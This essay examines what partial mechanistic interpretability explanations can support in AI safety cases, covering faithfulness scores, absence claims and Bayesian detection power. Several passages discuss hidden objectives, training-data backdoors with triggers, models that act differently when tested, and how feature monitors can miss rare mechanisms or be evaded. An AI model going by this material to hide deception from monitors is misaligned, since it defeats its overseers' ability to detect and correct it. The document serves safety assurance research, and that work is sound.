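# What partially faithful mechanistic explanations can support in AI safety assurance

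## What partial explanations leave out and what safety claims require

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process rather than chosen by a programmer. Anyone who has the weights can run the network and inspect every step. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that, in one sense, people already know everything about the network, but seeing millions of multiplications does little to help them understand why it gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore look for a mechanistic explanation, which is a shorter description of the network's steps in terms a person can follow.

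*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Most existing explanations don't fully meet the prediction requirement. They predict what the network does on many inputs, or account for most of its internal activity, but not all of it. This matters for safety assurance, the work of arguing from evidence that a system is safe enough to use, because a dangerous behaviour could lie in what they leave unexplained. Researchers disagree about how much a partial explanation can contribute to such an argument.

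### A network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer and one attention head. An attention head gives each item in the input a weight and passes on a mixture of information about the items in proportion to those weights.

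The explanation has two steps. First, the head gives larger numbers more weight. On average, raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, largely regardless of the other numbers in the list. Second, the head copies what it attends to, so attending to 41 raises the output score of 41. In the list 5, 41, 12, 40, at the average ratio, 41 receives about 77% of the weight, 40 receives about 23%, and 5 and 12 receive almost nothing. The number 41 therefore gets the highest score, and the network outputs it.

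Sharkey and colleagues describe this kind of reverse engineering as decomposing a system into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Gross and colleagues, who wanted to use the explanation in proofs about accuracy, split the computation into the path that sets the attention weights, the path that copies, and a direct path that bypasses the head. They also separated the effect of a number's size from that of its place in the list. To test whether place matters, they used ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes. Setting the place-dependent part of the attention path to zero changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so the head evidently does not need information about a number's place in the list.

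This is about as good as explanations of neural networks get, and it is still partial in two different ways.

The explanation does not cover every input. The copying step holds reliably only for numbers above about 6. If all four numbers are 6 or lower, the explanation gives no assurance that the network copies the right one, although the network may well do so. Of the 16.8 million possible lists, 2,401 are of this kind, or 0.014% (Gross and colleagues print 0.012%, apparently a slip). A tester who drew 1,000 lists at random would have about an 87% chance of drawing none of them. The networks also make mistakes. At an accuracy of 0.9992, a network gives the wrong answer for roughly 13,000 lists, and a description that ends with "and so it outputs the largest" is false for each of them. How much these missed inputs matter depends on who supplies the lists. Someone who numbers the days of the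 week from 0 to 6 and feeds those to the network would give it only lists from the 0.014% that the explanation does not cover.

The explanation also leaves out some parts of the network. The position-dependent terms and the entries of the direct path are small but not zero. In the attention path, the pattern "larger numbers get more weight" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, which the explanation does not describe. These undescribed parts are active on every input, including those where the explanation predicts the output perfectly.

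The two remainders can differ. An undescribed part may never change an answer, while a fully described part can misbehave on a few inputs, as the copying path may on small numbers. People who work on safety worry about an undescribed part that does nothing on almost every input and something drastic on a few. Ablating it would barely change average accuracy, so it would look harmless in an ablation test like the one above.

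### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

"The network attends to larger numbers and copies them" is an informal statement, and a researcher who wants to test such statements strictly needs a definition of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a network. Causal abstraction supplies one. It treats both as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. In the network the variables are thousands of internal numbers, the activations. In the algorithm they are a handful of meaningful quantities. An alignment assigns each quantity in the algorithm to a place in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, under that alignment, it correctly predicts the effects of interventions inside the network. With N for the network, A for the algorithm, b for an input and i for an intervention, the condition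 is

τ( N with i, run on b ) = A with ω(i), run on δ(b)

where δ translates the input into the algorithm's terms, ω translates the intervention, and τ translates the network's resulting state. Intervening first and translating afterwards must give the same result as translating first and intervening afterwards.

An explanation must match more than a network's outputs because many algorithms compute the same answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. For example, adding X and Y and then Z gives the same sum as adding Y and Z and then X, so only an experiment on the network's internals can tell which order the network uses.

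The usual experiment is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value with the one the network computes on another input. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. An interchange intervention can test the hypothesis that this network first computes P = X + Y and then adds Z.

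1. Run the network on a base input, 4 + 2 + 8. Under the hypothesis, P is 6 and the output is 14.
2. Run it on a source input, 3 + 9 + 7. Under the hypothesis, P is 12. Record the activations at the place where P is supposed to be.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite that place with the recorded activations and leave everything else to compute as normal.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. P is now 12 and Z is still 8, so the prediction is 20.

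If the network outputs 20, the swap succeeds. An output of 14 would suggest that the place does not hold P, or that the network does not use it. An output of 19, the correct answer to the source input, would suggest that the place already holds the complete sum. (In their own telling, Pîslar and colleagues add 3 and 9 to get 11, and so expect 19 where the right prediction is 20.)

The "place" is rarely a single neuron. Pîslar and colleagues looked for P in a group of up to 256 directions in a layer's output. They found these directions with a search that adjusts them until as many swaps as possible turn out as the hypothesis predicts. The search is therefore partly responsible for a high score, and a low score despite it is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

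### What the scores average over

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) consider a perfect abstraction unlikely for any network trained on a complex real-world task. In practice, researchers report how close an explanation comes to a perfect abstraction, mostly using three scores.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts:

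accuracy = (number of base–source pairs on which the swapped network and the swapped algorithm agree) / (number of pairs tested)

Geiger, Wu and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy as an average over every pair of base and source inputs. A language model has practically unlimited inputs, so researchers have to sample the pairs.

The share of performance recovered applies when the explanation is a claim about which parts of the network matter. Researchers disable everything else, or disable everything and then restore the named parts, and see how much of the behaviour comes back. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the restoring version as

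recovery = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

Here s is a measure of the behaviour, such as the margin by which the network prefers the right word to a wrong one. The clean run uses a normal prompt, and the corrupted run uses a version altered so that the behaviour disappears. The patched run uses the altered prompt with the named parts copied in from the clean run. A score of zero means that the named parts restore none of the behaviour, and one means that they restore all of it. The score averages over pairs of prompts and, where researchers test many candidate parts, over those too. Asiaee cuts each value off at 0 and 1 before averaging. This keeps the statistics well behaved, but if the named parts overshoot to 130% on a prompt, it counts as a perfect recovery, which hides a sign that some other part normally suppresses the behaviour.

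The share of activation variance reconstructed belongs to sparse autoencoders. A language model's activations at one point form a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the individual numbers rarely correspond to single concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each such vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, which researchers call features. Many of the features turn out to have a recognisable meaning. The rewritten vector x̂ is close to x but not equal to it, and the score is

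share reconstructed = 1 − (sum of |x − x̂|²) / (sum of |x − x̄|²)

where x̄ is the average activation and both sums run over a sample of text, one vector for each word or piece of a word. Unlike the other two scores, this one involves no behaviour at all. Imagine an activation made of two independent parts, one with a variance of 99 and the other with a variance of 1. A dictionary that captures only the larger part scores 99%. It scores 99% if the smaller part is noise, and it scores 99% if a later layer uses the smaller part to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. How large this leftover is in current models, and whether it is noise, are empirical questions.

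All three scores are averages, and Asiaee's main point is that an average has no meaning until someone states what it is taken over. He writes each behavioural score as an expected value over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. If an experimenter swaps each variable of the algorithm with probability 0.1, the score describes how the explanation holds up under mild disturbance. With probability 0.5, the same explanation of the same network faces a much harsher test and may well get a different score. The scores are also subject to sampling error. By the standard bound that Asiaee uses, estimating an average score to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests, if the experimenter fixes that number in advance.

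More tests make the average score more precise but do little to reveal rare failures. If an explanation breaks down completely on one input in 10,000, the score falls by only 0.0001. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both looked valid. So even a good score does not guarantee that an explanation is correct about the part of the network it covers.

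### Trading coverage for faithfulness

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be thoroughly misleading. Their adding network shows the problem. Up to layer 4, the activations hold the three numbers, X, Y and Z, separately, and by layer 11 only the finished sum remains. In between, no single hypothesis about partial sums fits well. The hypothesis that the network adds X and Y first does better than "Y and Z first" or "X and Z first", but all three fail on a good share of swaps. The network seems to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

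An older remedy was to look for the inputs on which the explanation is exactly right. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) took 1,000 examples and searched for the largest group in which swaps between every pair succeeded in both directions. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, since one failed swap is enough to exclude an example. Their own method sets a required accuracy, say 0.9, and assigns each input to one of several candidate algorithms that can include it without falling below that level. Inputs that fit no candidate are assigned to what they call the trivial model, in which the input determines the output and no intermediate steps are specified. This model is always perfectly faithful but explains nothing, so the strength of the explanation is the share of inputs not assigned to it.

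A second task, evaluating short expressions in true/false logic, had only 64 possible inputs. At a required accuracy of 100%, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs, and combinations of two covered 75% in one case and 88% in another. At 80%, every hypothesis covered every input. The same network and hypotheses can therefore be described as "perfectly faithful on three quarters of inputs" or "80% faithful on all of them", and an author who is free to leave inputs out can make the faithfulness figure as high as they like.

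The first of those two reports is more useful for an assurance argument because it lists the inputs for which nobody should rely on the explanation. But its accuracy figure counts only swaps between inputs in the same covered group, so it does not test what happens when activations from an uncovered input are swapped into a covered one. Drawing up the groups also required testing every pair of inputs, which for the adding task means 999,000 ordered pairs for each hypothesis. Nobody can enumerate the inputs of a general-purpose language model this way, so the boundary between covered and uncovered inputs would itself have to be estimated from samples.

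### Three kinds of safety claim

Engineers in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK's AI Security Institute has adopted a similar definition, which Anthropic used in a 2024 post sketching hypothetical safety cases for future AI systems. A safety case breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence such as a test result or an analysis.

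The requirements for using interpretability in such an argument can be modest. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable template in which one claim to support is that the interpretation method is "suitably faithful" to the model, with the necessary degree of faithfulness depending on the context. Their example is a DeepMind system that recommends referrals for eye disease. One network turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Doctors can check the diagnosis against the map. Both networks remain black boxes, but Ward and Habli accept the explanation as faithful because the claim concerns only the logic of the system as a whole.

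Whether the part an explanation leaves out matters therefore depends on the claim the explanation has to support. Claims about mechanisms come in three kinds.

A presence claim states that a network contains a certain mechanism, such as an attention head that copies the number it attends to. Interventions on that part of the network can establish the claim, and later findings about the rest of the network won't refute it, although an undescribed part may override the mechanism on some inputs. In safety work, presence claims often identify a problem, such as a feature that makes a model deceive users, and a partial explanation can be enough to show that the problem exists.

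A rate claim holds that some failure is rarer than a stated frequency on inputs from a stated source. "Fewer than one uniformly random list in 1,000 gets a wrong answer" is true of the average network in the largest-number experiment, and anyone can check it by running the network, without an explanation. Explanations become relevant to rate claims when the failure is too rare to turn up in testing. Inputs that an explanation misses bear directly on a rate claim. The source of the inputs also matters, because the claim no longer applies when they come from a different source, such as someone trying to cause the failure.

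An absence claim holds that the network has no mechanism of a certain harmful kind. One example is the claim that the largest-number network has no mechanism that makes it answer wrongly whenever the list begins with 17 and ends with 3. There are 4,096 such lists, 0.024% of the total. The network's accuracy of 0.9992 doesn't rule out this mechanism, because it allows about three times that many wrong answers. A description of the parts that handle ordinary lists doesn't rule it out either. To support the absence claim, someone must either account for every part that could contain such a mechanism or show that the examination had high detection power, meaning that it would probably have found the mechanism had one been there. For this network, the alternative is to run all 16.8 million lists. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four because that was the greatest length at which they could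 feasibly test every list. With five numbers, there are more than a billion lists.

The most important claims about advanced AI systems are absence claims. Anthropic's post describes a hypothetical developer who can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, and who must show that it is not secretly working against its operators. In the sketch that relies on interpretability, the developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer, identifies features connected with deception and harmful plans, and monitors them during use, ending the session if a feature of high concern becomes active. The central claim is that if concerning reasoning happens consistently enough to cause a bad outcome, it will activate the monitored features with high probability. The developer is therefore claiming that no dangerous reasoning runs through whatever the autoencoders fail to capture. To support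 this, the developer uses three planted-behaviour models, which are deliberately trained to have a hidden fault, and checks that the features become active every time one of them misbehaves. All of this evidence is hypothetical, and the post concludes that none of its sketches fully succeeds against the risk of sabotage.

### Recording the gaps

Safety engineers accept that an argument will have gaps, but they expect its writers to record them and justify leaving them open. In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, working in conventional safety engineering, defined an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a claim. They proposed that a safety case include a separate confidence argument alongside the main one. For each step, whether from evidence to claim or from smaller claims to a larger one, the confidence argument lists the known deficits, what the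 engineers did to reduce them, and why the remaining ones are acceptable.

Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby have developed since 2020, takes a more aggressive approach. Safety case developers must look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it, and answer each one or change the argument. Doubts they cannot fully answer stay in the record as residual doubts. Someone then has to estimate the risk each one carries and judge whether it is small enough to accept, bearing in mind that many small doubts can add up to a large one.

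Assurance deficits are easy to record and resolve for the largest-number network. One is that the copying step lacks support on lists with no number above 6, which an engineer can resolve by running 2,401 lists. Another is that the place-dependent terms have no description, which running every possible list would resolve. For a language model studied with a sparse autoencoder, the corresponding deficit is that the dictionary fails to reconstruct some share of the activations, and no one has shown that this share is free of harmful mechanisms. There are too many possible inputs to run them all, so the doubt remains. Under Assurance 2.0, someone must still estimate the risk it carries, knowing only the size of the unreconstructed activations.

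## The view that only near-complete explanations support safety claims

Some researchers think nobody could responsibly accept that kind of residual doubt about a language model, because knowing how much of the model is undescribed doesn't tell us what the undescribed part does. On this view, an explanation supports a claim that something is absent from the model only if it leaves almost nothing out. The argument depends more on logic than on the quality of current tools, so better tools would not answer it unless they described almost everything.

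An absence claim is about every mechanism in a network. If H(m) means that mechanism m is harmful, the claim is

for every mechanism m in the network, H(m) is false

A researcher who inspects some of the mechanisms and finds nothing harmful has established

for every mechanism m that the researcher inspected, H(m) is false

The first statement follows from the second only if the researcher inspected every mechanism, which is not the case when the explanation is partial. A single harmful mechanism in the undescribed part makes the absence claim false, however many harmless mechanisms the researcher describes.

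Rob Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, for 80,000 Hours in 2025. Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the 10%, or the 1%, that they did not understand. Nanda agreed. He had once hoped researchers might come to trust a model because there were "not enough things I don't understand left to contain the deception", but he no longer expects that to happen.

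### What a score of 99.9% leaves room for

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a network's output on 99.9% of inputs but misses a dangerous behavior that occurs on one input in a million. Over a million typical inputs, the explanation and the network disagree 1,000 times, and one of those disagreements is the dangerous one. The other 999 may be trivial, such as the choice between two synonyms. Adding the dangerous mechanism to the explanation would raise its score from 99.9% to 99.9001%, and explaining two of the synonym cases would raise it twice as much.

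A behaviour that occurs once in a million requests would appear about ten times a day in a service that answers ten million requests a day. Testers who drew inputs at random would need about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Nanda has asked how much of a model people would have to understand to be sure they had not missed a deceptive mechanism, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. If the percentage is the share of inputs on which the explanation matches the model, and the dangerous behavior occurs on one input in a million, even a 99.99% match could miss it.

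| Agreement with the network | Disagreements per million inputs | Dangerous share of the disagreements | Score once someone explains the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90.0001% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0001% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9001% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 99.9901% |

In every row, the unexplained remainder is large enough to contain the dangerous behaviour. Only a score above 99.9999% would rule this out, and that threshold assumes the behaviour occurs once in a million inputs. If it occurred once in a billion, the score would have to exceed 99.9999999%. Nobody knows the rate in advance, because nobody knows whether the behaviour exists.

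A harmful behaviour may also be rare because it occurs only under an unusual condition. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular phrase. The phrase might turn up in one in a trillion ordinary inputs, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. The condition could also be real-world use. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models are already good at telling when they are being tested and sometimes act differently when they are. If a model behaves badly only outside tests, a score computed on test inputs covers none of the inputs where it does so.

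Rare mechanisms can also form without an attacker. In an online discussion of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a study of how small networks memorise their training data, one participant pointed to a toy model trained on data with some repeated examples. The model had normal mechanisms for most inputs and "hard coded special cases which rarely activate" for others. The network was tiny and the special cases were harmless memorised examples, but they show that ordinary training can produce a general mechanism that accounts for nearly all the behaviour alongside exceptions that hardly affect an average, which is the structure that motivates the argument.

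### Listing every feature

If no average over inputs can show that a model never does something, researchers could examine the parts of the network instead. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes finding a complete set of the network's features and checking each one. He wants to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". He notes that such claims concern the worst case on inputs unlike any in training, whereas machine learning normally deals with expected values over a distribution of inputs.

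The idea is attractive because a network has a finite number of features, while its possible inputs are practically unlimited. If everything the network does is some combination of its features, a complete list of them covers even inputs that nobody has tried. A backdoor, for example, needs something inside the network that detects its trigger, and that detector would be on the list even if the testers never typed the trigger phrase.

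Because of superposition, researchers can't list a network's features by going through its neurons one at a time. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern spread over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Researchers therefore have to recover the features with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder and then show that they have recovered all of them. Olah says that the plan also depends on scaling the analysis up to large models, and he calls the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

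Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Thirty million is 3% of a billion. If researchers described 99.99% of a billion features, 100,000 would still be missing.

Even a complete list of a model's features might not be enough. *Critiques of Interpretability*, published by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, calls the plan of checking every feature "enumerative safety" and objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviours, which no single feature contains. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem in its hypothetical safety case based on interpretability. A feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" would probably become active when the model writes about Voldemort,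 the Harry Potter villain. A model that can write fiction needs such a feature, so the useful claim is about what the feature can influence, and the safety case would have to cover the connections between features as well. A billion features have about 500 million billion possible pairs, although most presumably have no important connection.

### The ambition of full understanding

The field has at times aimed for the completeness this argument requires. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as completely specifying a network's computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post expressing his personal opinion. He argues that a detailed understanding can help researchers distinguish between hypotheses they can't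 tell apart from behaviour alone, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers. He also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working.

Gao concedes that nobody has a completely rigorous definition of full understanding. He proposes measuring progress by replacing parts of the network's activity with what the explanation predicts, or with values the explanation treats as equivalent, and checking whether performance holds up. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones.

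His main example of progress is a comparison with a well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour in a small language model. That explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and did not attempt to explain the network's other main type of component. To make models easier to explain, Gao's group trained new ones in which most connections are zero. They explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons each. To check an explanation, they overwrote everything outside it with average values over the whole training data. Gao says that random neurons from these models are not nearly as easy to interpret as the ones in the explanations, so most of each network remains undescribed.

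He also doesn't hold that only complete explanations are useful. He counts progress on the weaker tests as progress, and he suggests that the same technique might explain a small slice of an existing model. A critic stated the strict requirement most plainly in the first reply to his post, arguing that answering a question about a model perfectly requires showing that "there's no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer". The critic sees this as a reason to give up on the goal, because a model absorbs much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it. Another commenter defends the goal, arguing that methods that look for a warning signal inside a model tend to lose their value when developers train against the signal, since the model may learn to hide it, and that a deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

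People on both sides of this dispute accept that an absence claim needs something close to complete knowledge, but they disagree about whether to pursue it. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that bear directly on safety and measuring success on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda described researchers who wanted to stop a Claude Sonnet model from recognising that it was in a test. He said that pursuing near-complete understanding had been basically useless there, and that a simple adjustment to the model's activations had worked. This case shows that partial methods can be useful, but it doesn't bear on whether they can support an absence claim.

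### Completeness relative to a property

The logical argument requires inspecting every mechanism that could be harmful, which may be far fewer than all the mechanisms in the network. To show that a network does not produce a harmful output, an explanation has to cover every path to that output, but it can leave out the rest of the network.

Suppose someone wants to show that the network that outputs the largest of four numbers never outputs 63 when all four are below 10. They have to account for everything that raises the score of 63 relative to the other scores on such lists, but they can ignore how the network ranks 12 against 40. They can't ignore the small undescribed terms, since each one adds something to the output scores and might favour 63. But they only need to show that those terms are too small to give 63 the highest score, which doesn't require knowing what the terms do.

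The central claim of Anthropic's hypothetical safety case is restricted in this way. It concerns only harmful reasoning, and the developer does not argue that the features correctly describe the model's computation. The relevant test is to switch off the monitored features in the models with planted harmful behaviour. If the behaviour continued, it would have to be using some other path. In the sketch, it stops in all three models. That would be good evidence that the features lie on every path to the behaviour in those models, but weaker evidence about a model whose fault arose in some other way.

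The sketch also tries to replace the percentage with a threshold based on the danger itself. The developer estimates the smallest number of training examples, B, that can reliably plant a backdoor, and the number of times, R, that a feature must occur before the sparse autoencoder learns it. If the autoencoder trains on a randomly chosen fraction f of the model's training data, it sees a minimal backdoor's examples about f × B times, so the requirement is

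f × B ≥ R, or f ≥ R / B

For example, a tenth of the data would be enough if B = 1,000 and R = 100, but a single pass through all of it would be too little if B = 100 and R = 1,000. Anthropic assumes that a deliberate backdoor needs fewer examples than a harmful tendency that arises naturally, so a dictionary good enough to catch the first would catch the second. The post still lists missing features among the problems that seem hard to deal with, and warns that the measured numbers might make the method impractical.

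Even if the autoencoder learns the right feature, someone still has to recognise it. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that the features of highest concern must rarely activate in harmless use, because the developer in the sketch withdraws the model if they do so more than a handful of times. But automatic labelling methods need examples in which the feature is active. The sketch's partial answer is to instruct or push the model to misbehave and see which features respond. This finds features behind the kinds of misbehaviour the developer thought to provoke, but may miss others.

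A restricted claim saves more work when researchers can locate the harm precisely. "The model never calls the payment tool unless the user asks" concerns one identifiable action, and a researcher can work backwards from it. "The model never deceives" gives no such starting point, because deception uses ordinary words and almost any output could be part of it. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a shared set of numbers that later layers read, so nearly every component has some path to nearly every output. The paths to deception may therefore include most of the network. Olah suggests that safety may only require ruling out "deliberate" failures, which would narrow the search, but he says it is very unclear how to define them. Nanda guesses that important capabilities such as deception belong to the orderly part of a model rather than to its long tail of odd heuristics.

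Separate explanations that together cover every input a network might receive could in principle support an absence claim as well as one explanation of the whole network would. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked what would follow if researchers could divide all the relevant data into small regions and explain the network separately in each, without a single explanation for the whole. Pîslar and colleagues did something close to this on a task with 64 inputs. With a language model, however, an input that contains a backdoor's trigger is among the most likely to fall outside the regions.

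So no particular percentage follows from the argument. Suppose a model has a billion features, and 10,000 of them can affect its decision to call the payment tool. A researcher could support the payment claim by describing only those 10,000, or 0.001% of the features, and showing that nothing else affects the decision. Describing 99.999% of the features would not be enough if the rest included one that triggers payments. Nanda's 99.99% might therefore be far more than is needed to support a claim or slightly too little, depending on what is in the other 0.01%.

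Describing 99% of a network's features would give a 99% chance of having described a harmful one only if the harmful feature were equally likely to be any of them. Sparse autoencoders learn features from repeated examples, so the features they miss are disproportionately rare ones. A mechanism designed to activate only on an unusual trigger is rare, so it is more likely than most to be missed.

### Behavioural testing falls short as well

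Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply the same strict requirement to testing a model's outputs. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and argue that many now presume evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. They consider testing sufficient for showing that a model has a capability or for bounding bias, but not for showing the absence of deception or hidden objectives. A model that conceals a hidden objective during an evaluation produces the same test results as a model that never had one. They therefore consider evidence from inside the model necessary for these claims, but say that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide that evidence on its own.

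Their case rests on an argument and their own reading of the documents, with no new experiment, but its central step is hard to dispute. Neither tests nor interpretability meets the completeness standard, which weakens that standard as a reason to prefer tests. The argument does not strengthen an absence claim that rests on a partial explanation.

Testing currently supports more modest claims better than explanations do. If testers draw three million inputs at random and see no dangerous behaviour, they can conclude with about 95% confidence that it occurs less than once per million inputs from that source. An explanation that agrees with the network 99.9% of the time gives no such bound. Neither method protects much against behaviour that appears only outside the tests.

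Nanda accepts that interpretability cannot guarantee that a model is not deceptive, and doesn't think anything else can either. He compares such a guarantee to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you. But he disagrees that partial work is therefore of little use. He thinks a method that finds deceptive models with medium reliability would be extremely valuable as one of several imperfect safeguards, provided that the people relying on it accept some chance that they have missed something.

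## The view that partial explanations still raise confidence

The completeness argument shows that nobody can deduce the absence of a harmful mechanism by examining only part of a network. But people who decide whether to release an AI system seldom have deductive proof of anything. An engineer who X-rays most of a weld and finds no crack has good reason to trust the weld more. Christopher Stephens makes this distinction in a paper on the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He agrees that a claim need not be true just because no one has proved it false. He then uses Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how far evidence should change a person's degree of belief, to consider evidence that only makes a claim more or less probable. Researchers who want to use partial explanations in safety cases can likewise ask how much a search should change their confidence that a model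 is safe, without requiring it to prove safety.

### Finding a problem

A presence claim doesn't need a complete account of the network. Suppose researchers who have described 2% of a model find a feature that makes it mislead users about its mistakes. They may use what they know about the feature to write a prompt that gets the model to mislead someone. Errors in the details of their explanation would then hardly matter, because anyone can run the prompt and see the result.

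Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a testing procedure produces a spurious finding with probability ε, one reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model is capable of that output by 1/ε. With ε at 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold. A test that finds nothing harmful barely changes those odds when the harm is rare, because a capable model would probably have passed it too.

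Partial explanations are therefore most convincing when they lead to a discovery. It is less clear how much a search that finds nothing supports a safety case.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, a goal it pursues without revealing it. Examiners search the model's internals with tools that describe only part of it. Their search would find the objective in 60% of models that have one and raise a false alarm on 5% of models that don't. They find nothing in the new model.

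Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden objective, and the examiners miss 40 of them. The other 900 have none, and the examiners clear 855. That makes 895 clean results, 40 of which are wrong, so the probability of a hidden objective is now 40/895, or about 4.5%. With p for the starting probability, d for detection power and a for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

P(hidden objective | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / ( p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a) )

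An alarm would have changed the developer's estimate much more. The same 1,000 models produce 60 true alarms and 45 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is correct is 57%. If an unrelated check with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate then confirmed the finding, the probability would exceed 99%.

Halving a 10% risk is a real gain, but 4.5% is still far too high if the hidden objective could lead to a catastrophe. This is what a clean result achieves at other levels of detection power, with the same starting probability and false-alarm rate:

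| Detection power | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.12% |
| 99.91% | 0.01% |

At a detection power of 5%, the examiners report hidden objectives no more often in models that have them than in models that don't, so a clean result provides no evidence. To bring the probability of a hidden objective down to one in ten thousand, they would need a detection power of about 99.91%, which means missing fewer than one hidden objective in a thousand. The requirement is lower if the developer has other grounds for confidence. If the probability before the examination were 1%, a power of about 99.1% would be enough, and if it were 0.1%, about 90.5% would be.

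The same arithmetic applies to behavioural tests. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 with the hypothesis that it does so on one in 2,000. A benchmark of 520 prompts with no harmful output multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by 0.77, while the examiners' clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 0.42. Although the hypotheses differ, the comparison shows that a mediocre search of a model's internals can be as informative as tests that developers already cite. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean benchmark of 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds of the worse hypothesis. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require another kind of evidence. Interpretability could be that evidence, but Kaur doesn't calculate how much it could contribute.

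Kaur models this view on medicine. Regulators once treated the absence of adverse events in small drug trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, they began to require trials large enough to detect the harms in question. They still considered trials informative, but held that a trial supports a claim in proportion to its statistical power.

### Detection power is not the share of the network explained

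The 60% in the example describes the search, and nobody can read it off a reconstruction score. A search succeeds only if the tools capture the harmful mechanism, the examiners look at it, and they recognise it for what it is. Suppose the tools capture 90% of hidden objectives in some form, the examiners look at the relevant features in 80% of those cases, and they recognise what they are looking at 83% of the time. Then

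d = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.83 ≈ 0.60

If a perfect dictionary raised the first number to 100%, detection power would rise only to 66%, because examiners would still overlook or misread the evidence for a third of the hidden objectives. Conversely, if every fault of a certain kind had to pass through the same few hundred features, examiners who understood only those features could find nearly all such faults.

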